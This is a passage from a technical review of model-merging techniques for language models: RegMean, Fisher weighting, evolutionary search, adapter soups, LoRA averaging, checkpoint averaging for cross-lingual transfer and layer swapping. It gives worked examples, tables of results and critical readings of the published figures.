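The diagonal of G records how strongly each feature occurs in the training inputs, and the other entries record which features occur together. If G₁ and G₂ are equal, the formula gives the plain mean. A model's owner can share G without sharing texts or labels, although Jin and colleagues warn that G may still leak some information about them.

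For example, suppose the two features count the words "lol" and "alas". The tweet model has nine training texts that contain only "lol" and one that contains only "alas", and its weights are (2, 0). The fairy-tale model has the reverse counts, and its weights are (0, 2). The plain mean of the weights is (1, 1). RegMean gives (9 × 2 + 1 × 0)/10 = 1.8 for "lol" and, by symmetry, 1.8 for "alas". Over all 20 texts, the squared differences from the original models' outputs add up to 7.2 with RegMean and 20 with the plain mean.

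The off-diagonal entries matter when words occur together. Suppose the tweet model has weights (1, 1) and was trained on a single text containing both words, while the fairy-tale model has weights (2, 0) and was trained on a single text containing only "lol". Each model outputs 2 on its own text. RegMean gives the weights (2, 0), which reproduce both outputs. The plain mean, (1.5, 0.5), outputs 2 on the tweet but only 1.5 on the fairy tale.

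A transformer contains many linear layers, and RegMean merges each one separately:

1. Run each fine-tuned model on some of its training texts and record the inputs to every linear layer. About 100 batches of 16 texts are enough.
2. Compute G for each layer, and multiply its off-diagonal entries by a factor α. Jin and colleagues mostly used 0.9, but 0.1 for T5-base.
3. Merge the layer's weights with the formula above.
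4. Take the plain mean of the remaining weights, such as the embeddings.

Shrinking the off-diagonal entries has the same effect as a penalty that keeps the merged weights close to the originals. Without shrinking (α = 1), merged pairs of T5-base or DeBERTa-large models did much worse. RegMean is optimal only for one linear layer at a time. In the merged network, each layer's inputs come from earlier merged layers, so they differ from the recorded ones.

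### Fisher-weighted averaging

Matena and Raffel (2021), in *Merging Models with Fisher-Weighted Averaging*, proposed a separate weighted mean for every weight j:

θ⁽ʲ⁾ = (F₁⁽ʲ⁾θ₁⁽ʲ⁾ + … + Fₖ⁽ʲ⁾θₖ⁽ʲ⁾)/(F₁⁽ʲ⁾ + … + Fₖ⁽ʲ⁾)

F is the Fisher information, the average squared derivative of the log-probability of a label with respect to the weight, with labels drawn from the model's own predictions. It is large when a small change in the weight would greatly change those predictions. The formula treats each fine-tuned model as the centre of a bell-shaped probability distribution over good weights, and a larger F makes the bell narrower. The merged weights have the highest joint probability under all the distributions, and they equal the plain mean if every bell has the same width.

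For linear regression with constant noise, F is proportional to the diagonal of G. Fisher-weighted averaging therefore matches RegMean in the first word example, but does not account for words occurring together. In the second example, it gives the weights (1.5, 1), which output 2.5 and 1.5 instead of 2 and 2. It also takes more compute than RegMean because it needs derivatives as well as an ordinary pass through the network.

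Matena and Raffel averaged five publicly available BERT classifiers on each of three GLUE tasks. Fisher weighting beat the plain mean on all three and performed about as well as an output ensemble. They also merged a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base with a copy that had extra pre-training on unlabelled scientific text. On a task about the purpose of citations, F1 rose from 70.5 to 73.2 with Fisher weighting and to 72.5 with the plain mean, but the standard deviations across five runs ranged from 1.7 to 3.2. On two other scientific tasks, neither method gained more than 0.7 points. The fine-tuned models were trained on labelled examples from the target field, so this experiment did not test merging on an unseen domain.

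### Emotions and names in unfamiliar text

Jin and colleagues fine-tuned one model on each of five emotion datasets, including dialogues, tweets and fairy tales. They merged the five models and tested the result on five other datasets, including election tweets and news headlines. For named-entity recognition, which finds names of people, places and organisations in text, they merged models from six genres, such as newswire and telephone conversations. The new test sets were CoNLL, which contains news text, and a set of tweets.

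The table gives OOD scores. Emotion scores are F1 averaged over six emotions. The joint model is trained on all the datasets together. All classifiers for the same task start from the same output layer.

| Method | Emotion, RoBERTa-base | Emotion, T5-base | Emotion, DeBERTa-large | CoNLL, RoBERTa-base | CoNLL, DeBERTa-large | Twitter, RoBERTa-base | Twitter, DeBERTa-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
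| Mean of single models | 21.71 | 30.30 | 20.76 | 67.91 | 69.76 | 44.50 | 41.10 |
| Best single model | 30.06 | 37.54 | 31.10 | 80.24 | 83.33 | 58.40 | 52.48 |
| Output ensemble | 11.92 | 28.10 | 12.55 | 85.45 (doubtful) | 80.58 | 48.43 | 48.59 |
| Plain mean of weights | 11.17 | 38.77 | 0.81 | 73.92 | 54.95 | 48.07 | 29.93 |
| Fisher-weighted | 20.67 | 37.84 | 5.80 | 68.68 | 42.13 | 45.81 | 26.05 |
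| RegMean | 22.75 | 39.58 | 16.40 | 78.27 | 80.43 | 50.70 | 46.76 |
| Joint model | 28.29 | 37.71 | 30.94 | 78.53 | 80.60 | 33.21 | 43.55 |

RegMean was the best merging method in all seven columns, but it beat the best single model only with T5-base, by 2 points. On tweets with RoBERTa-base, it scored almost 8 points below the best single model.

The RoBERTa ensemble's score of 85.45 on CoNLL is probably a copying error, because the paper gives the same figure for its ID score. The DeBERTa ensemble scored 86.40 on ID data but 80.58 on CoNLL, so we would expect a drop for RoBERTa too. Without the 85.45 on CoNLL, no ensemble in the table beats the best single model.

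On emotions, the ensembles did worse than a typical member. The classifiers decide yes or no separately for each emotion, so one model very confident in "no" can outweigh several that lean towards "yes". The model trained on dialogues, which scored only 8.22 on the new datasets, may have outweighed the others in this way.

Merging was more useful on the original domains than on new ones. On the five original emotion datasets, RegMean with RoBERTa-base scored 38.73, against 23.98 for the best single model. No single model was good at all five, so combining them could help a lot. On the new datasets, the merged model scored 7 points below the best single model.

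Merging models trained on separate domains was sometimes more robust than training one model on the pooled data, though usually it was not. On tweets, the jointly trained RoBERTa model scored 11 points below the mean of the single models, while RegMean scored 6 points above that mean. RegMean also beat joint training in two other comparisons.

### One weak ingredient

Jin and colleagues also merged every pair of RoBERTa emotion models with RegMean. Only two of the ten merged models outscored both of their source models on the new datasets. The best merged model combined the tweet model (29.90) with a model trained on people's accounts of their own emotional experiences (30.06) and scored 31.21.

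Seven of the ten merged models beat the mean of their two members. The other three all included the weak dialogue model, and no pair with that model scored above 17. The obvious remedy is to leave out such a model, which requires knowing which model will do badly on the new text. Jin and colleagues added models in order of their accuracy on labelled OOD validation data, and merging the first two was enough to beat the best single RoBERTa model.

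The merging rule matters less when the models are more alike. Jin and colleagues split each of eight GLUE datasets into two parts with different proportions of each label, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 1,000 examples from each part and merged the two models. The single models averaged 71.76, while merging by plain averaging scored 74.22, Fisher weighting 75.25 and RegMean 75.27. They tested the models on the ordinary GLUE validation sets, so the test data differed from the training data only in the mix of labels.

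### Why the base and the output layer matter

A plain mean of the DeBERTa emotion models' weights scored 0.81 on the new datasets and only 2.96 on the datasets the models had trained on. Averaging therefore caused the collapse, rather than domain shift. RegMean merged the same models and scored 38.31 on the datasets they had trained on, so their weights still contained useful information.

Starting the models' output layers from the same values prevents some of these failures. When each RoBERTa classifier's output layer started from different random values, the plain mean's OOD score fell from 11.17 to 0.00, and RegMean's fell from 22.75 to 15.53. This is probably because the rest of the network adapts to the output layer's starting values. Two models may then use different internal features to signal "joy", so the average of their output layers may work for neither. The output ensemble lost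 only about one point because it combines the models' predictions, not their weights.

One exception is Fisher weighting of the DeBERTa models with different output layers, which scored 32.04, slightly above the best single model and far above its score with a shared layer. Jin and colleagues suggest that Fisher weighting may produce a merged model very similar to one of the models it combines. If so, this score reflects a lucky choice of model more than a successful combination.

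T5-base needs no new output layer because Jin and colleagues turned the task into questions, such as whether a sentence expresses anger, which T5 answered with "yes" or "no" as text. It was also the only model whose plain mean beat the best single model. The output layer does not fully explain this, because DeBERTa's performance collapsed after merging even with a shared output layer. Jin and colleagues suspect that pre-training objectives also affect how well models merge.

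Neuron order does not seem to be the problem. In two fine-tuned RoBERTa models, the neurons with the most similar weights were still in the same positions. Reordering the neurons to match their activations made the averaged model far worse.

### An evolutionary search

In *Knowledge Fusion By Evolving Weights of Language Models*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) used labelled development data to search for a better combination. Their method, Evolver, has five steps:

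1. Start with the fine-tuned models as a population.
2. For each model θᵢ, pick two others at random, θᵣ and θₛ, and compute the mutant θᵢ + 0.5(θᵣ − θₛ).
3. Create an offspring that takes each weight from the mutant with probability 0.5 and from θᵢ otherwise.
4. Test the offspring on the development data, and let it replace θᵢ if it scores higher.
5. Repeat for several generations, then keep the best model or merge the final population with another method, such as TIES.

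They repeated the emotion experiment with more base models, including MiniCPM, a language model from 2024. The table shows OOD scores averaged over five seeds, with shared output layers where applicable.

| Base model | Best single model | Greedy soup | Plain mean | Evolver | TIES | TIES with Evolver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-base | 37.41 | 15.42 | 38.61 | 39.26 | 40.48 | 42.53 |
| MiniCPM | 38.93 | 31.70 | 40.21 | 42.48 | 41.35 | 42.86 |
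| RoBERTa-base | 29.46 | 13.43 | 11.56 | 17.53 | 22.63 | 24.11 |
| DistilBERT-base | 29.55 | 15.26 | 13.21 | 19.02 | 19.76 | 22.64 |
| DeBERTa-large | 31.07 | 4.67 | 0.24 | 13.33 | 16.88 | 18.74 |
| GPT-2 | 27.88 | 11.61 | 10.25 | 15.87 | 21.92 | 22.75 |

Evolver improved on the plain mean for all six base models, but it beat the best single model only for T5-base and MiniCPM, where the plain mean already beat it. TIES alone did better than Evolver for five of the six. The choice of base model mattered more than either method.

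The greedy soup's scores show how hard the best-single-model baseline is to beat. On the familiar datasets, the greedy soups for DeBERTa and GPT-2 scored exactly the same as the best single models, so each soup probably contained only that model. On the new datasets, these soups scored 4.67 and 11.61, while the best single models there scored 31.07 and 27.88. The model that does best on familiar data can therefore do very badly on new data. For the RoBERTa emotion models that Jin and colleagues tested, the baseline of 30.06 is also the highest of the five single models' out-of-distribution scores.

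A team without labels from the new domain should compare merging with its other options. TIES beat the greedy soup by 4.5 to 25 points. It also beat the single models' average score for every base model except DeBERTa, though by less than 0.1 points for DistilBERT. In this setting, merging mostly protects against picking the wrong model and seldom produces one better than all the models that went into it.

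### One adapter for each website

Adapters make it practical to keep many domain models because the models all share one frozen base. In *AdapterSoup*, Chronopoulou, Peters and colleagues (2023) trained a separate GPT-2 adapter to predict the next token in text from each of 21 websites, including newspapers, scientific journals and travel sites. For a new site, their method averages the adapters from the most closely related sites, with no further training.

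They compared two ways of finding related sites, both of which need about 100 unlabelled passages from the new one:

- **Similarity** turns passages from every site into vectors with a sentence-embedding model. The method ranks the training sites by their average cosine similarity to the new site and takes up to five that score above 0.15.
- **Clustering** fits 21 clusters to passages from the training sites and assigns each new passage to the nearest cluster. The method takes up to five adapters whose clusters each receive at least 10% of the new passages.

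For TripAdvisor, clustering selected adapters from Booking.com, Insider Pages and Lonely Planet. For a site of biomedical papers, it selected adapters from three sources of scientific articles.

The researchers tested the method on ten new sites and measured perplexity, which is lower for better predictions. A model that always gives the correct next token a probability of 1/25 has a perplexity of 25.

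| Method | Mean of ten new sites | TripAdvisor | Yelp |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 without an adapter | 27.6 | 40.4 | 36.2 |
| One adapter, chosen by similarity | 25.7 | 37.0 | 49.4 |
| One adapter, chosen by clustering | 25.1 | 37.7 | 44.3 |
| Mean of all 21 adapters | 24.3 | 37.0 | 36.2 |
| Mean of adapters chosen by similarity | 23.4 | 36.2 | 35.2 |
| Mean of adapters chosen by clustering | 23.1 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
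| Best single adapter for each site | 23.6 | 37.0 | 35.9 |
| Clustering plus the two best adapters | 22.7 | 33.4 | 33.4 |

The last two rows are oracles because they use test results to choose adapters, which a real user could not do. Averaging the adapters chosen by clustering still beat the best single adapter on seven sites and tied with it on three. This is stronger evidence for merging than the emotion experiments, where the best single model usually won.

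The paper reports averages of 24.4 and 24.0 for the two single-adapter rows, but its scores for the ten sites average 25.7 and 25.1. Chronopoulou and colleagues write that averaging all 21 adapters did worse than choosing one, but with the corrected averages it did better. Yelp accounts for nearly all of that difference, and the two approaches are about equal on the other nine sites.

Of the 21 adapters, 20 made GPT-2 worse at predicting Yelp reviews, some by a wide margin. Averaging all 21 exactly matched GPT-2's performance, so the harmful changes largely cancelled out. Averaging only well-chosen adapters improved on GPT-2.

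Another experiment suggests that some of this benefit comes from moving back toward the base model. Chronopoulou and colleagues trained 15 adapters on Booking.com alone, with different learning rates and data orders, and averaged them three at a time. The best soup for Booking.com had a perplexity of 10.0 there but 47.5 on Yelp. A soup of the adapters with the highest learning rate had perplexities of 27.7 on Booking.com and 37.7 on Yelp, close to GPT-2's 29.7 and 36.2. The researchers suggest that higher learning rates lead to more diverse representations. A simpler explanation is that these adapters differed so much that averaging cancelled most of what they had learned from Booking.com.

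The adapters must also start from the same random values. Chronopoulou and colleagues found that averages of adapters with different starting values performed poorly, which resembles the failure of the separately trained question-answering adapters.

All of this evidence concerns next-token prediction with a small model from 2019. Chronopoulou and colleagues did not test whether lower perplexity led to more accurate answers or labels, and they did not compare the cross-domain soups with output ensembles.

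### Two ways to average LoRA adapters

Engineers can average LoRA's two thin matrices, B and A, separately, or they can average the products BA. A small example shows how much the results can differ.

Two adapters of rank one, the smallest possible size, show how averaging the factors differs from averaging the products. The first has the column B₁ = (1, 0) and the row A₁ = (1, 0), and the second has B₂ = (0, 1) and A₂ = (0, 1). With matrix rows separated by semicolons, the products are [1 0; 0 0] and [0 0; 0 1], and their average is [½ 0; 0 ½]. Averaging the factors gives the column (½, ½) and the row (½, ½), whose product is [¼ ¼; ¼ ¼]. For the input (1, 0), the average of the products outputs (½, 0), while the averaged factors output (¼, ¼), so half of the intended change goes to the wrong output.

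In general, the product of the averaged factors contains cross terms:

[(B₁ + B₂)/2][(A₁ + A₂)/2] = (B₁A₁ + B₁A₂ + B₂A₁ + B₂A₂)/4

As in the network with two weights, the product of the averaged factors differs from the average of the products by −(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂)/4. *Amortizing Federated Adaptation* (2026) points out that a cross term such as B₁A₂ multiplies a factor trained on one dataset by a factor trained on another, so it doesn't match any trained adapter.

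The error disappears if the adapters share either factor. *CFLoRA* (2026) shows that if the adapters start from the same values of both factors, the error comes only from the product of the changes to the two factors. It is therefore small when training changes the factors little, which may be one reason a common starting point helps.

Averaging the products is simple when training is over, because the result can be added directly to the base weights. It is harder in federated learning, where several parties repeatedly train on private data and a server combines their adapters. The average of k products can have k times the rank of one adapter, so the server cannot turn it back into factors A and B for further training, as *Selective Aggregation for Low-Rank Adaptation in Federated Learning* (2024) notes. *FedEx-LoRA* (2024) solves this by continuing with the averaged factors and adding the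 difference between the averaged product and the product of those factors to the frozen weights.

*AdaMix* (Wang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2022) instead trains the factors to be interchangeable. Each layer has several versions of each of the adapter's two matrices. At every training step, the method picks a random version of each matrix, and an extra loss term encourages different combinations to give the same predictions. After training, it averages the versions of each matrix separately. Because training used many combinations of these versions, it also trained the cross terms.

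On GLUE with BERT-base, AdaMix's merged adapter scored 84.5 on average, against 83.2 for an output ensemble of four random combinations and 82.7 for full fine-tuning. With RoBERTa-large, removing the extra loss term lowered accuracy from 89.2% to 84.8% on RTE, a small dataset, but by only 0.2 points on the much larger MultiNLI. All the adapter versions were trained on the same task, and the scores come from in-distribution data, so AdaMix shows how to make adapters compatible but not whether averaging them helps on a new domain.

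### Adapters for newer language models

The closest recent method to AdapterSoup is test-time model merging, which Bertolissi, Hübotter and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Local Mixtures of Experts*. They divided a large collection of text into 100 clusters and trained one LoRA adapter on each. The method compares each prompt's embedding with the centre of every cluster, gives closer clusters more weight and discards those with very small weights. It then merges the remaining adapters by averaging the products of their low-rank matrices rather than the matrices themselves.

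The table gives perplexities on held-out text from English Wikipedia and on Python code from GitHub, for Llama-3.2-1B and Qwen2.5-1.5B.

| Model | Wikipedia, Llama | Wikipedia, Qwen | Python, Llama | Python, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.674 | 8.570 | 2.611 | 2.335 |
| One model fine-tuned on the whole collection | 7.849 | 7.702 | 2.581 | 2.317 |
| One selected adapter | 7.669 | 7.166 | 2.552 | 2.330 |
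| Ten adapters, merged | 7.510 | 7.080 | 2.492 | 2.287 |
| Ten adapters, output ensemble | 7.509 | 7.061 | 2.464 | 2.257 |

In all four columns, merging ten adapters beat both the single selected adapter and the model fine-tuned on everything. It nearly matched the output ensemble and added about 115 milliseconds per prompt, roughly the time the model takes to generate 20 tokens. The merging weights mattered, since in a version with 1,000 clusters, merging several adapters with equal weights gave no benefit on Wikipedia.

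The test text came from the same collections as the training text, so every prompt had closely related adapters available. These results support choosing adapters by similarity, as AdapterSoup does, but they do not show how well this works on text from a new source. On MMLU, merging 15 adapters trained on the benchmark's own training questions raised accuracy only from 48.10% to 48.96%. *Sci-LoRA* (2025) uses a similar weighted mixture of twelve adapters, one per scientific field, to rewrite research text for general readers, on the grounds that a text from one field often borrows ideas from others.

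Better adapter selection reduces the drop in performance on unfamiliar inputs but does not remove it. *Effective LoRA Adapter Routing using Task Representations* (2026) tests its selection method with Llama-2-7B and 48 curated adapters, and reports normalized scores of 101.2 on in-domain tasks and 88.4 in its out-of-domain setting. Adding adapters from a public repository raised the out-of-domain score to 89.6 but lowered the in-domain score to 100.2.

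Public adapters vary much more than the ones researchers train for these experiments. In *The Appeal and Reality of Recycling LoRAs with Adaptive Merging*, Liu, Je and colleagues (2026) collected 958 user-contributed LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and tried to reuse them on 62 tasks, with 100 labelled examples per task. The tasks range from science questions to open-ended text generation, so the test covers changes of task as well as domain.

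| Method | Mean accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Base model, prompt only | 46.7 |
| Plain mean of 30 random public adapters | 49.6 |
| Plain mean of all 958 | 49.5 |
| TIES with 30 random public adapters | 46.7 |
| 30 public adapters, weights tuned on the 100 examples | 65.2 |
| New adapter trained on the 100 examples | 65.7 |
| New adapter merged with 30 public ones, weights tuned | 67.5 |
| New adapter merged with 30 random-valued ones, weights tuned | 67.2 |

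The plain mean improved on the base model by only about 3 points. Tuning the merging weights helped far more, but it used labelled examples, and training a new adapter on the same examples worked just as well. Merging the new adapter with public ones added another 1.8 points. Almost all of that gain remained when Liu and colleagues replaced the numbers in the public adapters with random ones, so it came mostly from the tuning procedure rather than knowledge in the public adapters.

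Related adapters did help. When Liu and colleagues replaced the public adapters with ones they had trained on the other 61 tasks, merging them gave larger gains than merging random-valued adapters. This advantage shrank almost to nothing as they removed the most useful adapters from the pool. Chronopoulou and colleagues had several adapters on closely related subjects for some of their new sites, all with the same starting values and training settings. Collections of public adapters rarely have either the related subjects or the shared setup, and Liu and colleagues could not determine which matters more.

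## Does checkpoint averaging help transfer to languages without training data?

A team that needs to classify Swahili text may have labelled examples only in English. In zero-shot cross-lingual transfer, the team takes a model pre-trained on text in about 100 languages, such as XLM-R (a multilingual relative of RoBERTa), fine-tunes it on the English examples and runs it directly on Swahili. Multilingual pre-training gives sentences with similar meanings similar internal representations, whatever their language, so a classifier layer trained on the English representations often works for other languages too.

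Fine-tuning on English can also make the model worse at other languages. Without labelled Swahili examples, the team cannot tell which checkpoint still handles Swahili best.

### English scores are a poor guide

In *Don't Use English Dev*, Keung, Lu and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned multilingual BERT ten times on English document classification, using different random seeds. From each run, they kept the checkpoint with the best English validation accuracy. These ten checkpoints scored between 96.8% and 97.7% in English, but between 63.4% and 78.4% in French.

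Keung and colleagues also compared pairs of checkpoints whose accuracy in another language differed by at least half a point, and checked whether English validation accuracy differed in the same direction. It did so only 42% of the time for document classification in Japanese and 35% of the time for inference in Turkish, which is worse than chance. Validation accuracy in the target language differed in the same direction 98% and 85% of the time. They attribute the results below 50% to the model forgetting what it learned about other languages in pre-training as it improves on English.

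They recommend also reporting an "oracle" score, using the checkpoint chosen on validation data in the target language. This makes results more reproducible, but it is no longer zero-shot transfer, and a team with labelled examples in the target language would do better to train on them. In *Free Lunch*, Schmidt and colleagues trained question-answering models on English plus a few questions in each target language. Training on 50 questions per language with oracle selection gave an F1 of 66.2, while training on 100 and using the last checkpoint gave 68.2.

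### Averaging ten checkpoints

The main experiments in *Free Lunch* fine-tuned XLM-R-base on English data for four tasks:

- **Inference**, with training on MultiNLI and tests in 14 widely spoken languages, 11 languages of India, 10 indigenous languages of the Americas and Jamaican Patois.
- **Extractive question answering**, with only 3,696 English training questions and tests in eight languages.
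- **Named-entity recognition**, with training on Wikipedia text and tests on Wikipedia in 24 languages and news in 10 African languages.
- **Part-of-speech tagging**, which labels words as nouns, verbs and so on, in 32 languages.

Schmidt and colleagues saved a checkpoint after each of 10 passes through the data (20 for question answering) and averaged the weights of all the checkpoints equally, including the earliest. The table gives accuracy for natural language inference and F1 for the other tasks, averaged over five seeds and all test languages.

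| Task | Last checkpoint | Best on English | Average of all checkpoints | Best on target language (oracle) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 61.8 | 61.9 | 62.8 | 62.3 |
| Question answering | 54.2 | 54.8 | 54.9 | 56.5 |
| Named entities | 47.1 | 47.4 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Part-of-speech tags | 68.1 | 68.1 | 68.0 | 68.8 |

Oracle selection inflates scores by 0.4 to 3.6 points compared with selection on English, and by 5.5 points for named entities in African news. Part of this gain comes from picking a different checkpoint for each language, which would require a real system to store several models.

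Averaging checkpoints scored 1.0 point higher than the last checkpoint on natural language inference and 2.2 points higher on named entity recognition. Both gains are well above the variation between seeds. On question answering, averaging was no better than choosing a checkpoint by its English score, though that choice used 440 extra labelled English questions. Averaging made no difference to part-of-speech tagging.

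Averaging also made the choice of learning rate less important. Raising a constant learning rate from 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁵ cut the last checkpoint's inference accuracy from 61.0% to 57.3%, but the averaged model's fell from 62.7% to 61.7%. When the rate decayed during training, as in the table, the last checkpoint lost less than a point and the averaged model lost nothing. This fits the explanation that averaging removes noise left over from training, since a high constant rate leaves more of it.

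### Do distant languages gain more?

Whether checkpoint averaging helps depends on the task. On XNLI, the inference test for the 14 widely spoken languages, averaging raised accuracy over the last checkpoint by 1.3 points for the six European languages and 1.4 for the other eight. German gained 1.5 points and Chinese 0.8. Swahili gained the most, 2.4 points, but it also had the lowest accuracy, so it had the most errors to remove. Averaging removed about 6% of the errors in both Swahili and German.

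For the indigenous American languages, the gain was only half a point, from 39.6% to 40.1%. Random guessing would score about 33%, so the model had little ability in these languages before averaging. Averaging cannot add an ability that none of the checkpoints has.

Distance mattered much more for named entities. On Wikipedia, the eight European languages gained 0.8 points on average and the other 16 gained 3.0. Among those 16, Yoruba rose from 29.8 to 45.4 and Urdu from 53.1 to 59.2, while Kinyarwanda fell from 57.2 to 51.0. Yoruba alone accounts for more than a quarter of the total gain, and its scores varied by four to five points between seeds. In question answering, six languages gained and two, Finnish and Russian, lost.

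### One classifier head for several runs

Separate runs average poorly when each starts with its own random classifier layer, or head, as the merged emotion classifiers did. Schmidt and colleagues found that plain averages of such runs did no better than single runs here either. They solved this in three steps:

1. Fine-tune one model in the usual way.
2. Copy its trained head into several fresh copies of XLM-R, freeze the head, and fine-tune the rest of each copy with a different seed.
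3. Average the weights of these new runs.

The frozen head forces every run to produce representations that work with the same classifier. The method requires one extra training run, and any flaws in the first head remain in the final model.

Averaging every checkpoint from five such runs scored 63.5 on inference and 50.0 on named entities, both 0.7 points higher than averaging within one run. Averaging within one run therefore gave more than half of the total gain, as it did in the image experiments on DomainBed. On question answering, averaging every checkpoint from the five runs scored 54.3, slightly less than averaging within one run. Averaging only the last checkpoint of each run scored higher, at 55.1, probably because the early checkpoints had learned too little from such a small dataset.

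### Averaging a whole hyperparameter search

Teams often train models with many settings and keep the one that does best in English. In *One For All & All For One*, Schmidt, Vulić and Glavaš (2023) asked whether averaging all the models would be better. They fine-tuned XLM-R-large with 21 combinations of learning rate and batch size, three times each. They then randomly sampled up to ten runs with different settings and either selected one or averaged them all. The table shows mean results over ten random samples of ten runs each.

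| Method | Inference | Question answering | Named entities |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random run, last checkpoint | 76.5 | 71.9 | 40.8 |
| Best checkpoint on English | 77.6 | 71.7 | 39.9 |
| Average of the five best checkpoints on English | 77.7 | 73.8 | 42.8 |
| Average of all checkpoints from all runs | 78.3 | 74.2 | 48.4 |
| Best run on target languages (oracle) | 78.4 | 73.9 | 49.9 |

For question answering and named entity recognition, choosing the best of ten runs on English validation data was slightly worse than training once without selection. Averaging across all the runs beat selection by 0.7, 2.5 and 8.5 points, and came close to the oracle or passed it. Averaging needed no validation data in any language, and averaging just two or three runs matched or beat selecting from ten.

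Averaging only the five best English checkpoints did worse on all three tasks. Schmidt and colleagues explain that these checkpoints often come from the same run and are too similar. Image soups also did worse under distribution shift when their models were selected on ImageNet than when every model was included.

The large gains come partly from averaging checkpoints within each run. Averaging each run's checkpoints and then picking the run that does best on English gives scores of 77.6 on inference, 74.2 on question answering and 44.4 on named entities. Compared with that stronger baseline, averaging across runs adds 0.7 points on inference, nothing on question answering and 4.0 points on named entities.

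### Better transfer, or just fewer bad checkpoints?

In *Free Lunch*, the averaged model beat the oracle, which picks a good checkpoint for each language, by half a point on natural language inference. Avoiding bad checkpoints could not explain this gain, so at least on this task, averaging produced a model better than the individual checkpoints. On named entity recognition, some checkpoints were better than the averaged model, which closed a little over half of the gap between the last checkpoint and the oracle.

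A model can improve in every language, including English, without getting better at transfer. The detailed results in *One For All & All For One* can be used to check for this. The table averages them over the 18 settings with learning rates above the lowest.

| Task | English, last checkpoint | English, averaged | Other languages, last checkpoint | Other languages, averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
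| Inference | 88.7 | 89.4 | 75.3 | 76.8 |
| Question answering | 74.8 | 76.6 | 72.4 | 73.4 |
| Named entities | 85.3 | 85.4 | 40.3 | 44.0 |

On the inference task, averaging gained twice as many points in other languages as in English, but it removed about 6% of the errors in both. On question answering, English gained more than the other languages. For these two tasks, averaging seems to improve the model in general, including in other languages. On named-entity recognition, English barely changed while other languages gained more than three points, which looks like a real improvement in transfer.

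Even that improvement may come mainly from handling a change of domain rather than a change of language. The training text comes from Wikipedia, but 19 of the 44 named-entity test sets contain African news, so the topic and style change along with the language. Schmidt and colleagues report very large gains on the news sets and roughly none on the Wikipedia sets. With the smaller XLM-R-base, however, averaging also gained 2.2 points on Wikipedia, so the change of domain cannot fully explain the gains.

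Averaging might also help by undoing some of the forgetting. Early checkpoints are usually closer to the base model, so including them moves the averaged weights back toward it. On named entity recognition, models that had moved less from the base transferred better. With a batch size of 16, the lowest learning rate gave an F1 of 81.9 in English and 45.9 in other languages, while a rate 15 times higher gave 86.0 and 41.0. Comparing checkpoint averaging with interpolation toward the base would test this explanation, but neither paper does so.

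Early checkpoints can also be too close to the base model. At the lowest learning rate and largest batch size, the averaged model scored 49.8 on question answering, against 70.9 for the last checkpoint. English validation data would help discard checkpoints that have not yet learned the task.

### Swapping layers in large language models

XLM-R is an encoder from 2019. Current language models, which generate text, offer another option. A team can train one model on a task in English and another on general text in the target language, then combine them. Task arithmetic adds the two task vectors with the same coefficients in every layer. Layer swapping instead takes each layer from the model in which that layer matters most.

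In *Layer Swapping for Zero-Shot Cross-Lingual Transfer in Large Language Models*, Bandarkar, Muller and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on English maths problems to make a maths expert, and another on non-maths instructions in another language to make a language expert. Language training mostly changed the first and last layers, while maths training mostly changed the second half of the network. Resetting the maths expert's first five and last two layers to their base values did not hurt its maths. They therefore replaced the lowest three to five of the maths expert's 32 layers, and up to two of the highest, with layers from the language expert, and averaged the two experts' weights in a few layers at the boundaries.

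The table gives accuracy on MGSM, the translated word problems from the MonoSoup test. The expert columns give the mean over three checkpoints, and the merging columns give the mean over the nine possible pairs.

| Language | Base | Language expert | Maths expert | Plain average | Layer swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 24.8 | 24.7 | 29.5 | 29.3 | 32.4 |
| Telugu | 12.0 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.9 | 22.7 |
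| Bengali | 29.2 | 33.5 | 38.3 | 36.8 | 37.1 |
| Japanese | 33.6 | 35.9 | 42.7 | 38.7 | 38.5 |

Swapping beat the maths expert by about three points in Swahili and Telugu but scored lower in Bengali and Japanese. Over the four languages, both averaged 32.7%. The paper's claim of a 10% advantage therefore overstates the benefit of the default configuration. Swapping seems useful when the base model is weak in the target language, since a maths expert can already transfer its skill to a language the base model handles well. In Swahili, a single model trained on both datasets scored 32.1%, almost the same as the swapped model.

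The experiment is also not strictly zero-shot, because Bandarkar and colleagues chose the maths experts partly by their average MGSM score across languages. This kind of selection inflates results for encoders.

Bandarkar and Peng (2025), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Model Merging for Cross-Lingual Transfer in LLMs*, repeated the comparison with four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters in Swahili, Bengali and Telugu. Mean accuracy was 19.0% before fine-tuning, 20.4% after training on the mixed data and 21.5% after layer swapping. With LoRA, mixed training scored 19.7% and layer swapping 20.8%. Layer swapping's 1.1-point lead may be slightly too large, because they usually reported the best of three ways of dividing the layers, and mixed training has no equivalent choice.

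Training only the layers that each expert would contribute lowered the score from 21.5% to 20.4%, although the researchers had expected it to help. Training every layer and then discarding some of the changes worked better, perhaps because the extra freedom during training led to better updates in the layers they kept.

Crisostomi reports larger gains from merging whole models with optimized coefficients. Merging an English maths model with versions of Mistral-7B fine-tuned for other languages raised accuracy on translated GSM8K by 10% to 20% over both originals. But an answer counted only if it was correct and in the target language, which puts an English maths model at a disadvantage, so some of the gain may come from answering in the right language. *BYOL* (2026) uses a similar merge for languages with little text, combining a language expert with a multilingual model to preserve the multilingual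 model's other languages and safety behaviour.

### Reasoning in the user's language

Current reasoning models usually reason in English, even when the question is in another language. Lasbordes, Chatelain and Seddah (2026), in *Rethinking the Multilingual Reasoning Gap with Layer Swap*, trained versions of Qwen3-8B to reason in French, German, Spanish, Chinese or Swahili, using about 10 billion tokens of translated examples per language. They then replaced layers 13 to 22 (13 to 20 for Chinese) with those of a version trained in English. The table gives mean scores on five benchmarks of maths, science, general knowledge and code. The last column covers models trained on questions in the same language but with English reasoning.

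| Language | Reasons in that language | After the swap | Reasons in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 72.4 | 74.7 | 75.0 |
| German | 72.6 | 75.2 | 75.7 |
| Spanish | 72.4 | 74.8 | 74.3 |
| Chinese | 70.8 | 71.6 | 73.9 |
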